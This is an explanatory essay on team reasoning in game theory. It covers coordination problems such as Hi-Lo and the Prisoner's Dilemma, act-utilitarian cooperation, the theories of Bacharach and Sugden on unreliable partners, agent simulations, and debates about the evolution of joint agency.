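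Even odds can also lead to a bad result. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives an example in which both players again receive the same amount in each cell. With the options relabelled Hi and Lo, it looks like this:

| Payoff to each player | Column player: Hi | Column player: Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Hi | 10 | 5 |
| Row player: Lo | 0 | 6 |

If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo, the row player expects 7.5 from Hi and 3 from Lo, so she chooses Hi. The column player expects 5 from Hi and 5.5 from Lo, so he chooses Lo. They get 5 each, which is less than they would get if both chose Hi or both chose Lo. If each then replies to the other's last choice, she switches to Lo, he switches to Hi, and they get 0. If they keep revising this way, they alternate between 5 and 0 and never reach the 10 that both want.

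### Players who maximise each other's payoffs

Berge equilibrium, which the French mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957, replaces selfish players with complete altruists. A combination of strategies is a Berge equilibrium if no player's payoff would rise if the others changed their strategies while she kept hers. In a two-player game, it is a Nash equilibrium of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. In an example from Colman and colleagues, a jazz lover and his wife, who prefers classical music, are each choosing a recording as an anniversary present for the other, and each picks what the other likes.

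This works very well in two of the three games. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gives the partner more, and, as Aumann pointed out, so does hunting stag in the Stag Hunt. An altruist therefore cooperates, or hunts stag, without having to guess what her partner will do. Gold and Colman write that the most a payoff transformation can do for the Stag Hunt is to turn it into a Hi-Lo game. That is true if players maximize the plain sum of payoffs, but not if they are extremely altruistic, because a player who gives more than 7/8 of the weight to her partner's payoff hunts stag whatever he does.

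Swapping the players' payoffs in Hi-Lo leaves the game unchanged, because each 2 is replaced with a 2 and each 1 with a 1. Both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are Berge equilibria, a result that Colman and colleagues find surprising.

### Benevolent agents in ethics

Moral philosophers studied this problem through act-utilitarianism before anyone called the game Hi-Lo. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Act-utilitarians count everybody's good equally, so if they agree about what is good, they have no conflicts of interest, and one might expect a group of them to cooperate perfectly.

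D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that act-utilitarians would be unable even to make promises or tell each other the truth. Much of the good in keeping a promise comes from somebody relying on it. But people have reason to rely on an act-utilitarian's promise only if she will have reason to keep it, and she will have that reason only if they rely on it. David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians to the premises in his description of the case. People who already have a habit of telling the truth can also reason from their knowledge of that habit.

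Hodgson thought that act-utilitarians could not benefit from agreements. Regan claims only that their being act-utilitarians doesn't guarantee that they will, and he supports this with a simpler case. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Suppose neither pushes. Either agent would have made things worse by pushing alone, so both did what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than it could have been. Regan judges acts by their actual consequences, whatever the agents believed, so the worse outcome isn't due to ignorance or bad judgement. If both had pushed, they would also have acted rightly.

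The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill in this situation would simply see what to do. Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious that both should push, but act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious, because both agents also satisfy that theory when neither pushes.

Another defence is that Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so the theory must require the same act of both, and pushing is the better act for both to do. Regan replies with a case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. By the symmetry argument, both should push. But if both push, either could have improved the outcome by not pushing, and both act rightly only if exactly one of them pushes.

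Agreeing beforehand to push is not enough either. If Poof breaks the agreement, Whiff does the most good by breaking it too, so they can both break it and both act rightly. Breaking an agreement may do harm by weakening a general practice of keeping agreements, but only where that practice exists. Where people generally ignore their agreements, keeping one is unlikely to start the practice.

Regan also discusses a larger example, from Gerald Barnes, about a thousand people living under a dictator. An uprising of 500 would succeed, and anything smaller would end in executions. If nobody rebels, each person is right to stay at home, given what the others are doing.

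Hayward concludes from problems of this kind, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, that utilitarians should recognise reasons that apply to teams as well as reasons that apply to individuals. Regan's own answer is co-operative utilitarianism, in which each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave.

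## How agency transformation works

Regan's co-operative utilitarian already does most of what later writers call team reasoning. The general theory uses the same procedure without the utilitarianism, since a group may have aims other than the greatest total good. A team reasoner comes to see the decision as one for her group, ranks the combinations of actions open to the group by how well they serve its aim, and does her part in the best one. In this way, Winks can decide to pass left without first predicting Kane's run.

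### From "we want" to "I should"

To show that this is reasoning in the ordinary sense, Gold and Sugden write it out as a schema, a list of premises followed by a conclusion. They begin with one person's decision:

1. I must choose left or right.
2. Left leads to outcome A, and right leads to outcome B.
3. I want A more than I want B.
4. Therefore, I should choose left.

The collective version puts "we" in place of "I" and combinations of actions in place of single actions. In Hi-Lo it looks like this:

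1. We must choose (Hi, Hi), (Hi, Lo), (Lo, Hi) or (Lo, Lo).
2. These pay each of us 2, 0, 0 and 1.
3. We want the 2 more than the 1 or the 0.
4. Therefore, we should choose (Hi, Hi).

In both the individual and the collective version, the reasoner takes an aim as given and works out how to achieve it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that someone who accepts the individual version can reject the collective one only by denying that a group can be an agent. On their account, even two strangers pushing a car can be a group agent, as long as each of them thinks about what "we" want and what "we" should do.

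The two versions seem to contradict each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player can reason that she should defect, and also that she and the other player should not both defect. Gold and Sugden reply that she can't hold both sets of premises at once. Reasoning about how to achieve an aim requires an agent who has that aim, and she can't treat herself both as a separate agent and as part of a larger one in the same piece of reasoning. She may well feel pulled both ways, but this kind of reasoning can't settle the matter, just as it can't settle what someone should want when she is unsure.

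The collective version ends with what "we" should do, but each player controls only her own action. Gold and Sugden therefore give a fuller schema for a single member of a group S:

1. I belong to S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. Every member wants U, a measure of how well the group does, to be as high as possible, and this is also common knowledge.
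4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other, and this is common knowledge too.
5. Therefore, I should do my part of A.

In premise 2, identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent pursuing a single aim, which is more than being fond of the other members or wishing them well. S can also contain only me, in which case premise 2 means that I regard myself as an agent, and the schema becomes ordinary individual reasoning.

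Premise 4 requires a single best combination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so they can't use the schema to choose a side. Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do in such cases.

In Hi-Lo, U is naturally set equal to the payoff that both players receive. (Hi, Hi) then has the highest U, so each player concludes, unconditionally, that she should choose Hi. A player who makes best replies can conclude only that she should choose Hi if she expects her partner to choose it, which is how the regress in the previous section started. The team reasoner must still believe that her partner identifies with the pair, but that is a belief about how he sees the problem, and she can hold it without first predicting his choice.

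In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose U is the average of the two payoffs. U is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so each player concludes that she should cooperate.

The step from "we should do A" to "I should do my part of A" can be questioned, because a player who accepts that the pair should cooperate would still get more for herself by defecting. Bacharach thought the step was a matter of logic, since someone who believes that she and a person she meets on a path should both keep left can't consistently deny that she should keep left. Gold acknowledges that not everyone accepts this inference, but points out that ordinary decision theory has a similar difficulty. A person who decides in the evening to get up early for a run depends on her morning self to do it, and her morning self may prefer to stay in bed. Anyone who thinks it can be rational for her to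 get up because the plan was best for her as a whole already accepts a similar inference.

### What the group wants

The schema doesn't specify the group objective U. In Hi-Lo this hardly matters, because any sensible U ranks (Hi, Hi) first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players' interests partly conflict, and theorists disagree about what U should be.

Bacharach hypothesized that a group's objective ranks one outcome above another whenever the first Pareto-dominates the second. He also expected group objectives to include some principle of fairness. He offered both as predictions to test, not as part of the definition of team reasoning. He even allowed that a group objective could in principle harm some members, since he thought group identification could explain why people give their lives for nationalist movements.

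The Pareto principle alone is too weak to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. It ranks joint cooperation above joint defection, but it doesn't rank joint cooperation against the outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because the exploiter prefers those. It therefore rules out only one of the four outcomes, joint defection, and premise 4 fails.

The sum or average of the members' payoffs ranks every outcome. Bacharach used the average in an example in 1999, but Gold explains that team reasoning doesn't require it, as some readers have assumed. She adds that the sum requires more information than the Pareto principle because it involves comparing one person's utility with another's. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying all of the column player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten leaves the game and its Pareto ranking unchanged. But joint cooperation now adds up to 3 + 30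 = 33, while the outcome in which the row player cooperates and the column player defects adds up to 1 + 40 = 41. A group that maximises the sum would now want the row player to let herself be exploited.

For Robert Sugden, the purpose of team reasoning is mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off for having reasoned as a team member. Players who reason individually in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each, and joint cooperation is the only outcome that gives both of them more. Sugden's objective can also conflict with maximizing the sum of utilities, even when it is clear how to compare them. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 4, exploitation would produce a total of 7 and joint cooperation only 6. Sugden's team would still reject exploitation, because the exploited player gets only 1.

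The choice of objective also affects what a team reasoner does when she isn't sure that her partner is one too.

### New payoffs for a new agent

Team reasoning also involves a payoff transformation, since the group's payoffs can differ from every member's. But Gold distinguishes it from the kind that Fehr and Schmidt proposed, which converts monetary payoffs into the utilities on which the same individual acts, whereas team reasoning goes from the payoffs that guide an individual to those that guide a group. Gold and Sugden call this change in payoffs "part of a more fundamental agency transformation".

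Changing only the payoffs, while each player still chooses individually, is simpler and sometimes enough to produce cooperation. With the numbers used so far, a player who wants to maximise the pair's average payoff cooperates whatever her partner does, because she gives his payoff half the weight and any weight above one third is enough.

Gold and Sugden use a Prisoner's Dilemma with different numbers to show that this doesn't always work. Joint cooperation pays 8 each, joint defection pays 6 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players want to maximise the average, the game becomes:

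| Average payoff | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is effectively a Hi-Lo game. A player who expects her partner to defect now defects for the good of the pair, because cooperating alone would lower their average payoff from 6 to 5. She should cooperate only if she thinks her partner is more than 25% likely to cooperate.

A benefactor, in Bacharach's terms, has adopted the group's objective but still chooses a best reply to what she expects others to do. In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) says that a benefactor asks "What should I do for us?", while a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" The benefactor cares about the group but looks at the decision from her own position, whereas the team reasoner looks at it from the group's.

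The philosopher Susan Hurley separated the two changes in general terms. Individualism, she argues in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), takes it for granted that the individual is the unit that acts rationally, though people can judge actions by their consequences without fixing the unit in this way. Who acts is one matter, and whose evaluations determine which consequences are good is another, so either can change without the other. In Gold and Sugden's game, the four possible pairings look like this:

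| | Individual objective | Group objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual unit** | Each player maximises her own payoff. Both defect and get 6. | Each player is a benefactor. Both may cooperate and get 8, or both may defect and get 6. |
| **Group unit** | The pair carries out the joint plan that is best for the row player. She defects, he cooperates, and they get 10 and 0. | The pair carries out the joint plan with the highest average. Both cooperate and get 8. |

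A group can act as a unit in pursuit of one individual's objective. In professional cycling, for example, a whole team may ride to a common plan whose aim is for its leader to win. Acting as a group therefore doesn't guarantee a fair or even a generous result.

The same choice can also come from different cells of the table. In one of Gold and Sugden's examples, two people play Hi-Lo as individuals, and each thinks the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo, so both choose Hi. Two others identify as a pair, see that (Hi, Hi) is best for the pair, and also choose Hi. An observer would see no difference, but Gold and Sugden say that only the second pair has a collective intention, because only their reasoning refers to the group as an agent.

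### Best plans and stable plans

Bacharach (1999) made the relation between benefactors and team reasoners precise. He proved that every optimal team plan is a Nash equilibrium among benefactors, but that not every Nash equilibrium among benefactors is an optimal team plan. His model covers players who may belong to one of several teams, with some probability for each, but the reason is easiest to see when everyone belongs to the same team:

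1. Let A be a combination of actions that gives the highest possible U.
2. Change one member's action and leave the others as they are. The result is another combination, so its U can't be higher than A's.
3. A benefactor's payoff is U, so no benefactor can gain by leaving A alone. A is therefore an equilibrium among benefactors.

An equilibrium among benefactors need not be the best plan, because each benefactor compares a combination only with those she could reach by changing her own action. In Hi-Lo, (Lo, Lo) is an equilibrium with a U of 1, although (Hi, Hi) would give 2. If the players had ten labels, and matching on them gave a U of 1, 2 and so on up to 10, benefactors would have ten equilibria in which they match, and only one would be the best plan. Whiff and Poof, when neither pushes the button, are benefactors in the worse equilibrium, and their group is everybody.

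Gold concludes that a pair of team reasoners is better at achieving the group's objective than a pair of benefactors. Benefactors can settle on the worse equilibrium, or fail to coordinate because each aims for a different one.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had already studied the same gap in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Their teams are organisations whose members share one goal but have different information. For example, two salespeople at a small factory may each know what customers in their own town will pay, while the cost of production depends on how many orders they accept between them. A team plan gives each member a rule for deciding what to do based on what she observes. Marschak and Radner call a plan person-by-person satisfactory (other writers say person-by-person optimal) if no member could raise the team's expected payoff by changing only her own rule.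 Every optimal plan meets this condition, but a plan that meets it can still be far from optimal.

In 1962 Radner had found conditions under which the gap closes. Roughly, the team's payoff must be a smooth, concave function of the members' decisions, which rules out separate peaks with a dip between them. Two members' decisions can be drawn as a position on a map, where one chooses how far north to go, the other chooses how far east, and the height of the ground is the team's payoff. On a smooth, rounded hill, a spot where no step along either axis leads up must be the summit. On a sharp diagonal ridge it need not be, because a step north or a step east may lead down while a step in both directions leads up. A workshop's payoff has this shape if one person makes bicycle frames, another makes sets of wheels, and unmatched parts are worthless. If both make ten, neither helps by making eleven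 alone. Hi-Lo has two separate peaks, so Radner's result doesn't apply to it. The gap matters for any method that improves a joint plan one member at a time, as some learning algorithms do.

Marschak and Radner could treat the choice among person-by-person optimal plans as a calculation because an organisation's designer can hand out the best plan's rules. Winks and Kane have no designer. Bacharach proposed that each member does the designer's calculation himself and then follows the rule it assigns him. Most theorists of team reasoning believe that no credible payoff transformation could reproduce the result, a view that Duijf calls the incompatibility claim in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*.

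### Who chooses the unit?

The account so far assumes that the players identify with the group. Hurley thinks that people can ask whether they should identify with it. She proposes that they survey the units of agency possible in their circumstances, ask which should act, and contribute to that one. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela also held that a person can sometimes choose rationally between thinking as "I" and thinking as "we".

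But someone has to do this choosing. Petersson, who is sceptical, takes up an argument from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. Suppose that before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player decides whether to ask "What should I do?", which leads her to defect, or "What should we do?", which leads her to cooperate. If both ask about "we", they get 3 each, and if both ask about "I", they get 2 each. If they ask different questions, the one who asks about "I" gets 4 and the other gets 1. The choice of question is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who wonders which question *she* should ask will pick "I", and a player who wonders which question *they* should ask will pick "we", so moving the decision up another level only repeats the problem.

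In Hi-Lo, an individual can't gain by exploiting her partner, so she has no such motive to avoid the "we" question. But asking it leads her to choose Hi, which from her own point of view is a good idea only if she expects her partner to choose Hi too, so she is back in the regress that team reasoning was supposed to end.

The argument counts against the view that a player can reason her way into a group simply by asking what would best serve her aims. It counts equally against treating the individual as the rational default, because a player who starts by asking what she herself should do has already assumed that the individual is the unit. Hurley can answer the argument in a way Bacharach can't, because she believes in agent-neutral goals, which ought to be pursued without being any particular agent's goals. A player could use these goals to compare units. Bacharach recognised only goals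 that belong to some agent. Whether a person can rationally choose her unit therefore depends largely on whether agent-neutral goals exist, which game theory can't settle. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people morally ought to identify with the whole of humanity, but admits that she has no argument that rationality requires it.

Bacharach argued that people do not choose whether to reason as individuals or as a team. In his theory, a frame is the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation, and a team reasoner's frame must include "we". He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. A player who notices mainly that both would gain from cooperating may see a problem for "us", while one who is struck by her partner's chance to double-cross her may see a problem for "me". Neither is mistaken, and each can reason correctly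 from what she sees. Hi-Lo offers no opportunity for a double-cross, so Bacharach expected it to prompt the "we" frame more reliably.

This avoids the regress, but it limits Bacharach's account. He can explain why it is rational for people who identify with a group to cooperate, but he can't say that others ought to identify with it. Petersson thinks this is about right. He observes that people don't switch at will from fearing something to hoping for it, and that they probably can't switch at will to a group's point of view, although they can change the conditions that encourage it.

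Gold notes that the same difficulty arises for individuals. In the 1980s many shoppers cared whether an orange came from South Africa, while others treated all oranges as the same. Both kinds of shopper can use decision theory to work out how to act on their preferences, but there is no accepted theory for determining which kind has divided up the options correctly.

Margaret Gilbert's account gives people more control over whether they form a group. On her view, people become a "plural subject" by openly committing themselves to one another, which obliges them to act accordingly. If one person asks "Would you like to dance?" and the other accepts, there is now a "we" that is dancing. (Bacharach, in notes for an unwritten chapter, used the same invitation as an example of one person changing another's frame.) Gilbert's account explains well how a group can form at a definite moment. It doesn't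 show that forming one serves each person's aims, because a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would exchange commitments and then defect. Gold and Sugden conclude that if commitment creates the team, it is rational for members to do their part because it is rational to keep commitments, rather than because doing so achieves an aim.

Sugden treats team reasoning as a way of reasoning that people may or may not endorse, and doesn't claim that it is valid for everyone. A person who endorses it acts on it only when she has reason to believe that the others will too. Someone who is quite sure that her partner will do his part can still decide not to reason this way.

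## Team reasoning when partners may not reason as a team

The team reasoning schema requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, and real groups often lack this knowledge. Winks may see the next pass as a problem for the pair while Kane thinks about his own goal tally, and Winks may have no way to tell. Bacharach's answer was circumspect team reasoning, in which a member looks for the best plan for the group while allowing for the chance that some members won't follow it.

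### The best plan for an unreliable team

In Bacharach's model, as Gold sets it out, each member independently identifies with the group with probability omega (ω). A member who identifies follows the group's protocol, which lists an action for each member to take if she is reasoning as part of the team. A member who doesn't identify reasons as an individual, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma she defects. The best protocol is the one with the highest expected group payoff, taking into account the chance that one or both members don't follow it.

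Take the players' average as the group payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with its values of 3, 2.5 and 2 for two, one and no cooperators. If the protocol tells both to cooperate, both do so with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected group payoff is

3ω² + 2.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 2 + ω

A protocol in which only one of them should cooperate gives 2 + ω/2, and one in which both should defect gives 2. Joint cooperation is therefore the best protocol whenever ω is above zero. If ω is 0.2, a team reasoner cooperates even though her partner will defect four times out of five.

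Gold shows that cooperation is best at any ω if a split, where one player cooperates and the other defects, is no worse for the group than joint defection. If a split is worse, the best protocol depends on ω. Let the group payoff be 1 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint defection and a negative number f for a split:

1. Telling both to cooperate gives ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)f.
2. Telling both to defect gives 0. Telling only one to cooperate gives ωf, which is negative, so that is never the best protocol.
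3. Cooperation is therefore optimal when ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)f ≥ 0. Dividing by ω and rearranging gives ω ≥ 2f/(2f − 1).

In Gold and Sugden's version of the game, the average payoff is 8 for joint cooperation, 6 for joint defection and 5 for a split. On the new scale, these become 1, 0 and f = −0.5, so the threshold is −1/−2, or one half. The threshold falls to one sixth if f = −0.1 and rises to four fifths if f = −2.

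Bacharach used this model to explain why many people cooperate and many defect in one-shot experiments. He also thought it fitted the fact that many people find it obvious that they should cooperate, while many others find defecting just as obvious. Under the model, the share of players who cooperate should equal ω when ω is above the threshold and be zero when it is below, so a low but positive rate of cooperation in a game with a high threshold would count against the model.

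The model also assumes that team reasoners know ω. Bacharach proposed that a person who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets some sense of how likely others are to do so. This makes ω common knowledge among the people who need it, but their sense of it may be inaccurate. He also noted that identifying with a group might not always lead to team reasoning. If 80 per cent of people identify with the group and three quarters of those reason as a team, ω is 0.6.

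When members know in advance who will not reason as a team, they can choose the best plan for the rest to follow, which Bacharach called restricted team reasoning. In Barnes's example, a thousand people live under a dictator, and an uprising needs 500 of them. If everyone knows that a particular 400 will never join, the other 600 can still rebel successfully. If 600 will never join, the remaining 400 should stay at home. Regan's co-operative utilitarians, who first find out who is willing to cooperate, reason in much the same way. Bacharach preferred the circumspect version because it is more general, and because people often don't know who will identify with the group or what the others will do.

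He called the general setting an unreliable team interaction. Pacuit and Roy (2010) define it formally in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*. It consists of a set of people, a set of teams they might act for, a payoff function for each team, and a probability for each way of assigning people to teams. A team can consist of one person, so Winks and Kane have three possible teams: Winks alone, Kane alone and the pair. Each person acts for exactly one team on any occasion. In equilibrium, each team's protocol is the best it can have given the other teams' protocols. Pacuit and Roy point out that this is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the teams are the players.

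### When Hi is the wrong plan

Applying the model to Hi-Lo requires an assumption about what people who don't identify will choose, since individual reasoning doesn't tell them. Suppose they play Lo. For example, Winks and Kane's club might have trained for years to attack down the right, so that a player who isn't thinking about the pair habitually goes right.

If the protocol is Hi for both, the expected group payoff is 2ω² + (1 − ω)². If it is Lo for both, everyone plays Lo and the payoff is 1 for certain. Hi is better when 3ω² is greater than 2ω, that is, when ω is above two thirds. (The earlier formula gives the same answer with f = −1.) At ω = 0.5, the possible protocols compare as follows:

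| Protocol for members who identify | Expected group payoff |
|---|---|
| Both play Hi | 0.75 |
| One plays Hi, the other Lo | 0.5 |
| Both play Lo | 1 |

A circumspect team therefore chooses Lo here, even though (Hi, Hi) is still the best outcome for everyone.

A benefactor, who wants what is best for the pair but chooses her own best reply, may choose differently. Suppose she expects her partner to play Hi if he identifies and Lo if he doesn't. She then expects 2ω from Hi and 1 − ω from Lo, so she plays Hi whenever ω is above one third. At ω = 0.5, she expects 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo. If her partner is a benefactor with the same expectation about her, both keep playing Hi, and the pair averages 0.75 when it could have had 1. Neither can fix this alone, because if only one switches to Lo, the average falls to 0.5.

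In the ordinary Hi-Lo game, benefactors can get stuck on Lo. Here they get stuck on Hi, so team reasoning's advantage can't simply be that it favours the more attractive label. Pacuit and Roy make the same point about a Prisoner's Dilemma, where benefactors can't rule out an equilibrium in which they cooperate more readily than is good for the team. The benefactors' threshold is f/(2f − 1), half the team's. In Gold and Sugden's game, the benefactors' threshold is one quarter and the team's is one half.

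The two-thirds threshold depends on what players who don't identify with the team do. If they toss a coin between Hi and Lo, Hi is the best plan at any ω above zero. The threshold also depends on chance determining separately whether each player identifies. If a shout from the captain either made both players think as a pair or left both to their habits, they would never mismatch, and the Hi plan would average 1 + ω.

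The threshold also depends on when the plans are evaluated. Bacharach evaluates them from the pair's point of view, before either player knows whether she will identify. But by the time a player is working out the plan, she has identified, so she knows that at least one member will follow it. For her, the Hi plan is worth 2ω and the Lo plan is worth 1, so the threshold is one half. At ω = 0.6, the Hi plan is worth 0.88 beforehand, less than the Lo plan, but 1.2 to a player who has already identified. Pacuit and Roy listed what is rational at this later stage as an open question.

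### Refusing to be exploited

Sugden's objection, which is more basic than the timing, is that the people who follow the plan can end up worse off than if everyone had defected, while the whole gain goes to people who ignore it. In Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma, circumspect team reasoners cooperate at ω = 0.6, which raises the average payoff from 6, the payoff when everyone defects, to 6.24. But players who identify average only 4.8 (8 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise), while players who don't identify average 8.4 (10 with probability 0.6 and 6 otherwise).

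This conflicts with Sugden's aim of mutual advantage, though Bacharach's theory permits it. In Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning, a member does her part only if she has reason to believe that all the others identify with the group, accept its objective, and also endorse and act on mutually assured team reasoning. By "reason to believe" he means that she can infer it from what she accepts as true, by rules she accepts as valid. As Gold reads him, a player who isn't sure of her partners doesn't reason as a team member, so she never risks being exploited.

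At ω = 0.9, a player who follows the cooperative plan averages 7.2, compared with 6 from joint defection, but a player who insists on being sure still rejects the plan. In this game, following the plan gives a team reasoner a higher average payoff than joint defection once ω is above three quarters. Bacharach's rule has her start cooperating at a lower ω, and Sugden's at a much higher one. Gold concludes that Sugden's team reasoners don't maximise expected utility when they are uncertain, so team reasoning as such doesn't require maximising it.

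Sugden's second condition also refers to itself. Two people who both endorse mutually assured team reasoning, but have no evidence about each other, will both hold back. The assurance has to come from elsewhere, and Sugden suggests public acts of commitment or long experience of how people in a population behave. Lewis's reply to Hodgson similarly relied on people's existing habits of truth-telling.

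### Players who waver

Bacharach's theory takes ω as given, which he regarded as a gap. *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning* (Smerilli, 2014) describes two ways he tried to fill it. First, he made ω depend on how far the players' interests agree, which later researchers measured by the correlation between their payoffs. Second, he proposed the interdependence hypothesis, which predicts that people tend to identify as a group when they would all prefer some outcome to the one that individual reasoning can produce, and can reach it only together.

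The correlation measure does not account for which strategies produce which payoffs. It is −0.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, and it stays at −0.8 if the two split outcomes are swapped, so that a lone cooperator gets 4 and a lone defector gets 1. But after the swap, cooperation is dominant and both ways of reasoning lead to it.

The interdependence hypothesis explains why someone might move from "I" to "we", but not why she might move back. Fear of a double-cross, which Bacharach mentioned, could move her back, but Smerilli shows that it is hard to fit into his theory. A player who fears a double-cross imagines that her partner might defect because he expects her to cooperate and believes she expects the same of him. She must therefore understand both ways of seeing the game, whereas Bacharach's group identifier is committed to one.

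Smerilli's players can waver between individual and team reasoning, reaching a conclusion in one mode and then checking it in the other. If a player starts Hi-Lo as an individual and arrives at (Lo, Lo), she sees that "we" could do better and switches to team reasoning. If she starts from "we" and arrives at (Hi, Hi), she has no individual reason to leave, so she stays. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she never settles, because joint defection is bad for "us" but "I" could gain by defecting from joint cooperation.

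To turn this into a value for ω, Smerilli measures the temptation to leave each solution. The pull towards "we" grows with what the pair would gain by leaving the individual solution together, and the pull towards "I" grows with what each player would gain by unilaterally leaving the team solution. In her example, the best joint plan gives each player 10, the only Nash equilibrium gives each 1, and a player who abandons the joint plan alone gets 15. The pair's temptation is 10 − 1 = 9, and each player's is 15 − 10 = 5. If these temptations are the rates of switching, with the two players' temptations added together, a player spends 9/(9 + 5 + 5) = 9/19 of the time in the "we" mode, so ω is about 0.47.

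The values of ω are less certain than the idea behind them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, all three temptations are 1, so the same rule gives an ω of one third. Smerilli gives one half, which would follow from averaging the two players' temptations instead of adding them. Her theory requires only that larger temptations make switching more likely, so it is consistent with both calculations. The choice matters in Gold and Sugden's version, where all three temptations are 2 and the threshold for cooperation is one half. Averaging again gives an ω of one half, but adding gives one third, in which case even the players who identify should defect.

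### Simulated populations

Simulating a mixed population of team reasoners and individual reasoners can show whether team reasoning is beneficial when partners vary. In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) placed 100 simulated agents on a grid to play a mixture of Hi-Lo, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma games with their neighbours. The team reasoners followed Bacharach's model with an adjustable ω. These agents tried different values of ω and mostly kept to those that had recently earned them the highest payoffs, which need not be the true values. The other agents did not learn. They defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose randomly in the other two games.

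Team reasoners did relatively well when they often played Hi-Lo and Stag Hunt, and relatively badly when they often played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the other agents exploited them. Everyone did better as the share of team reasoners rose, except when the agents played only Hi-Lo.

The comparison favoured the team reasoners, as Noichl and Marx recognise, because randomising is a poor way to play Hi-Lo and only the team reasoners could learn. They therefore reran it with individual reasoners who also estimated ω and then did what was best for themselves. These agents still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they played Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt exactly as the team reasoners did, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. An individual who knows that more than a third of her possible partners will play Hi has a self-interested reason to play it too. Team reasoners can create that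 expectation, which individual reasoning alone does not supply, but individual reasoners then benefit from it as well.

As long as the mixture included some Prisoner's Dilemmas, average payoffs still rose with the share of team reasoners. Noichl and Marx conclude that which type survives would depend on how selection works. Individual reasoners will probably win if agents survive by outscoring their neighbours, but team reasoners may do better if agents survive by reaching a fixed payoff. Noichl and Marx also report that, in earlier evolutionary models, team reasoning died out in Amadae and Lempert's 2015 Prisoner's Dilemma model but seemed stable in Newton's somewhat different 2017 model.

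*Choosing to Cooperate* (Elsenbroich and Payette, 2020) reports a more optimistic result from simulations of a repeated public goods game with 100 players. In each round, every player contributed either one unit or nothing, and the contributions were tripled and shared equally among all the players. Team reasoners started certain to contribute and individualists certain not to. After each round, each player moved her probability of contributing towards the share of the other players who had just contributed. Over 4,500 runs, the initial team reasoners fell noticeably behind the individualists only if they adapted slowly. The public good collapsed only when there were few team reasoners and everyone adapted fast.

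These agents, though, copy the cooperation they see instead of working out a joint plan. At the fastest speed of adaptation, their rule is tit-for-tat: they repeat what others did last time. The individualists follow the same rule, so they become more cooperative when others contribute. On average the rule leaves the overall level of cooperation unchanged, which is why wealth rose almost in proportion to the initial share of team reasoners. The simulation shows that cautious cooperators needn't remain victims for long, but people who simply return others' cooperation would produce the same pattern.

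### Cooperation without joint agency

Some theories of human evolution give a central role to joint agency, the capacity to act as a "we". The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that it evolved only in humans, as partners came to depend on each other for food, and that it made human morality possible. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, doubt that a single capacity of this kind could explain so much.

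Their simplest argument is that cooperation doesn't need joint agency. Bacteria sustain public goods, and in evolutionary models of the Stag Hunt, cooperation regularly evolves once players can send simple signals or tend to meet others of their own type. We also can't tell from a cooperative equilibrium how the players reached it. If joint agency requires sophisticated thought, it probably arrived too late to explain how complex cooperation began, but if it requires very little, it is common in nature and can't be what sets humans apart.

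Their animal cases lie between these extremes. When wolves in Yellowstone hunt elk, packs of more than four do no better than packs of four, apparently because some wolves leave the work to others. When they hunt bison, which are far more dangerous, success rises with pack size up to about eleven. Packs of four or fewer are only about half as likely to go after bison as after elk. Off Hawaii, groups of 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a tight circle and take turns to feed, with no sign of cheating. Downes and colleagues see elements of joint agency in both species. They suggest that joint agency draws on many separate abilities, such as following another's gaze and keeping track of partners, each with its own evolutionary history.

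The wolves hold back from hunting bison when too few others are likely to take part. This resembles circumspect team reasoning, but a wolf that can see how many others are there would behave the same way if it considered only its own chance of a meal.

This is a strong objection to treating the spread of cooperation as evidence that team reasoning evolved. It is much weaker against the claim that people now reason as teams, because that claim is about how people think, not where the ability came from. Gold makes a related point about group selection, the theory that a trait can spread because it helps groups compete. Group selection is mathematically similar to team reasoning, but either theory could be true even if the other were false.

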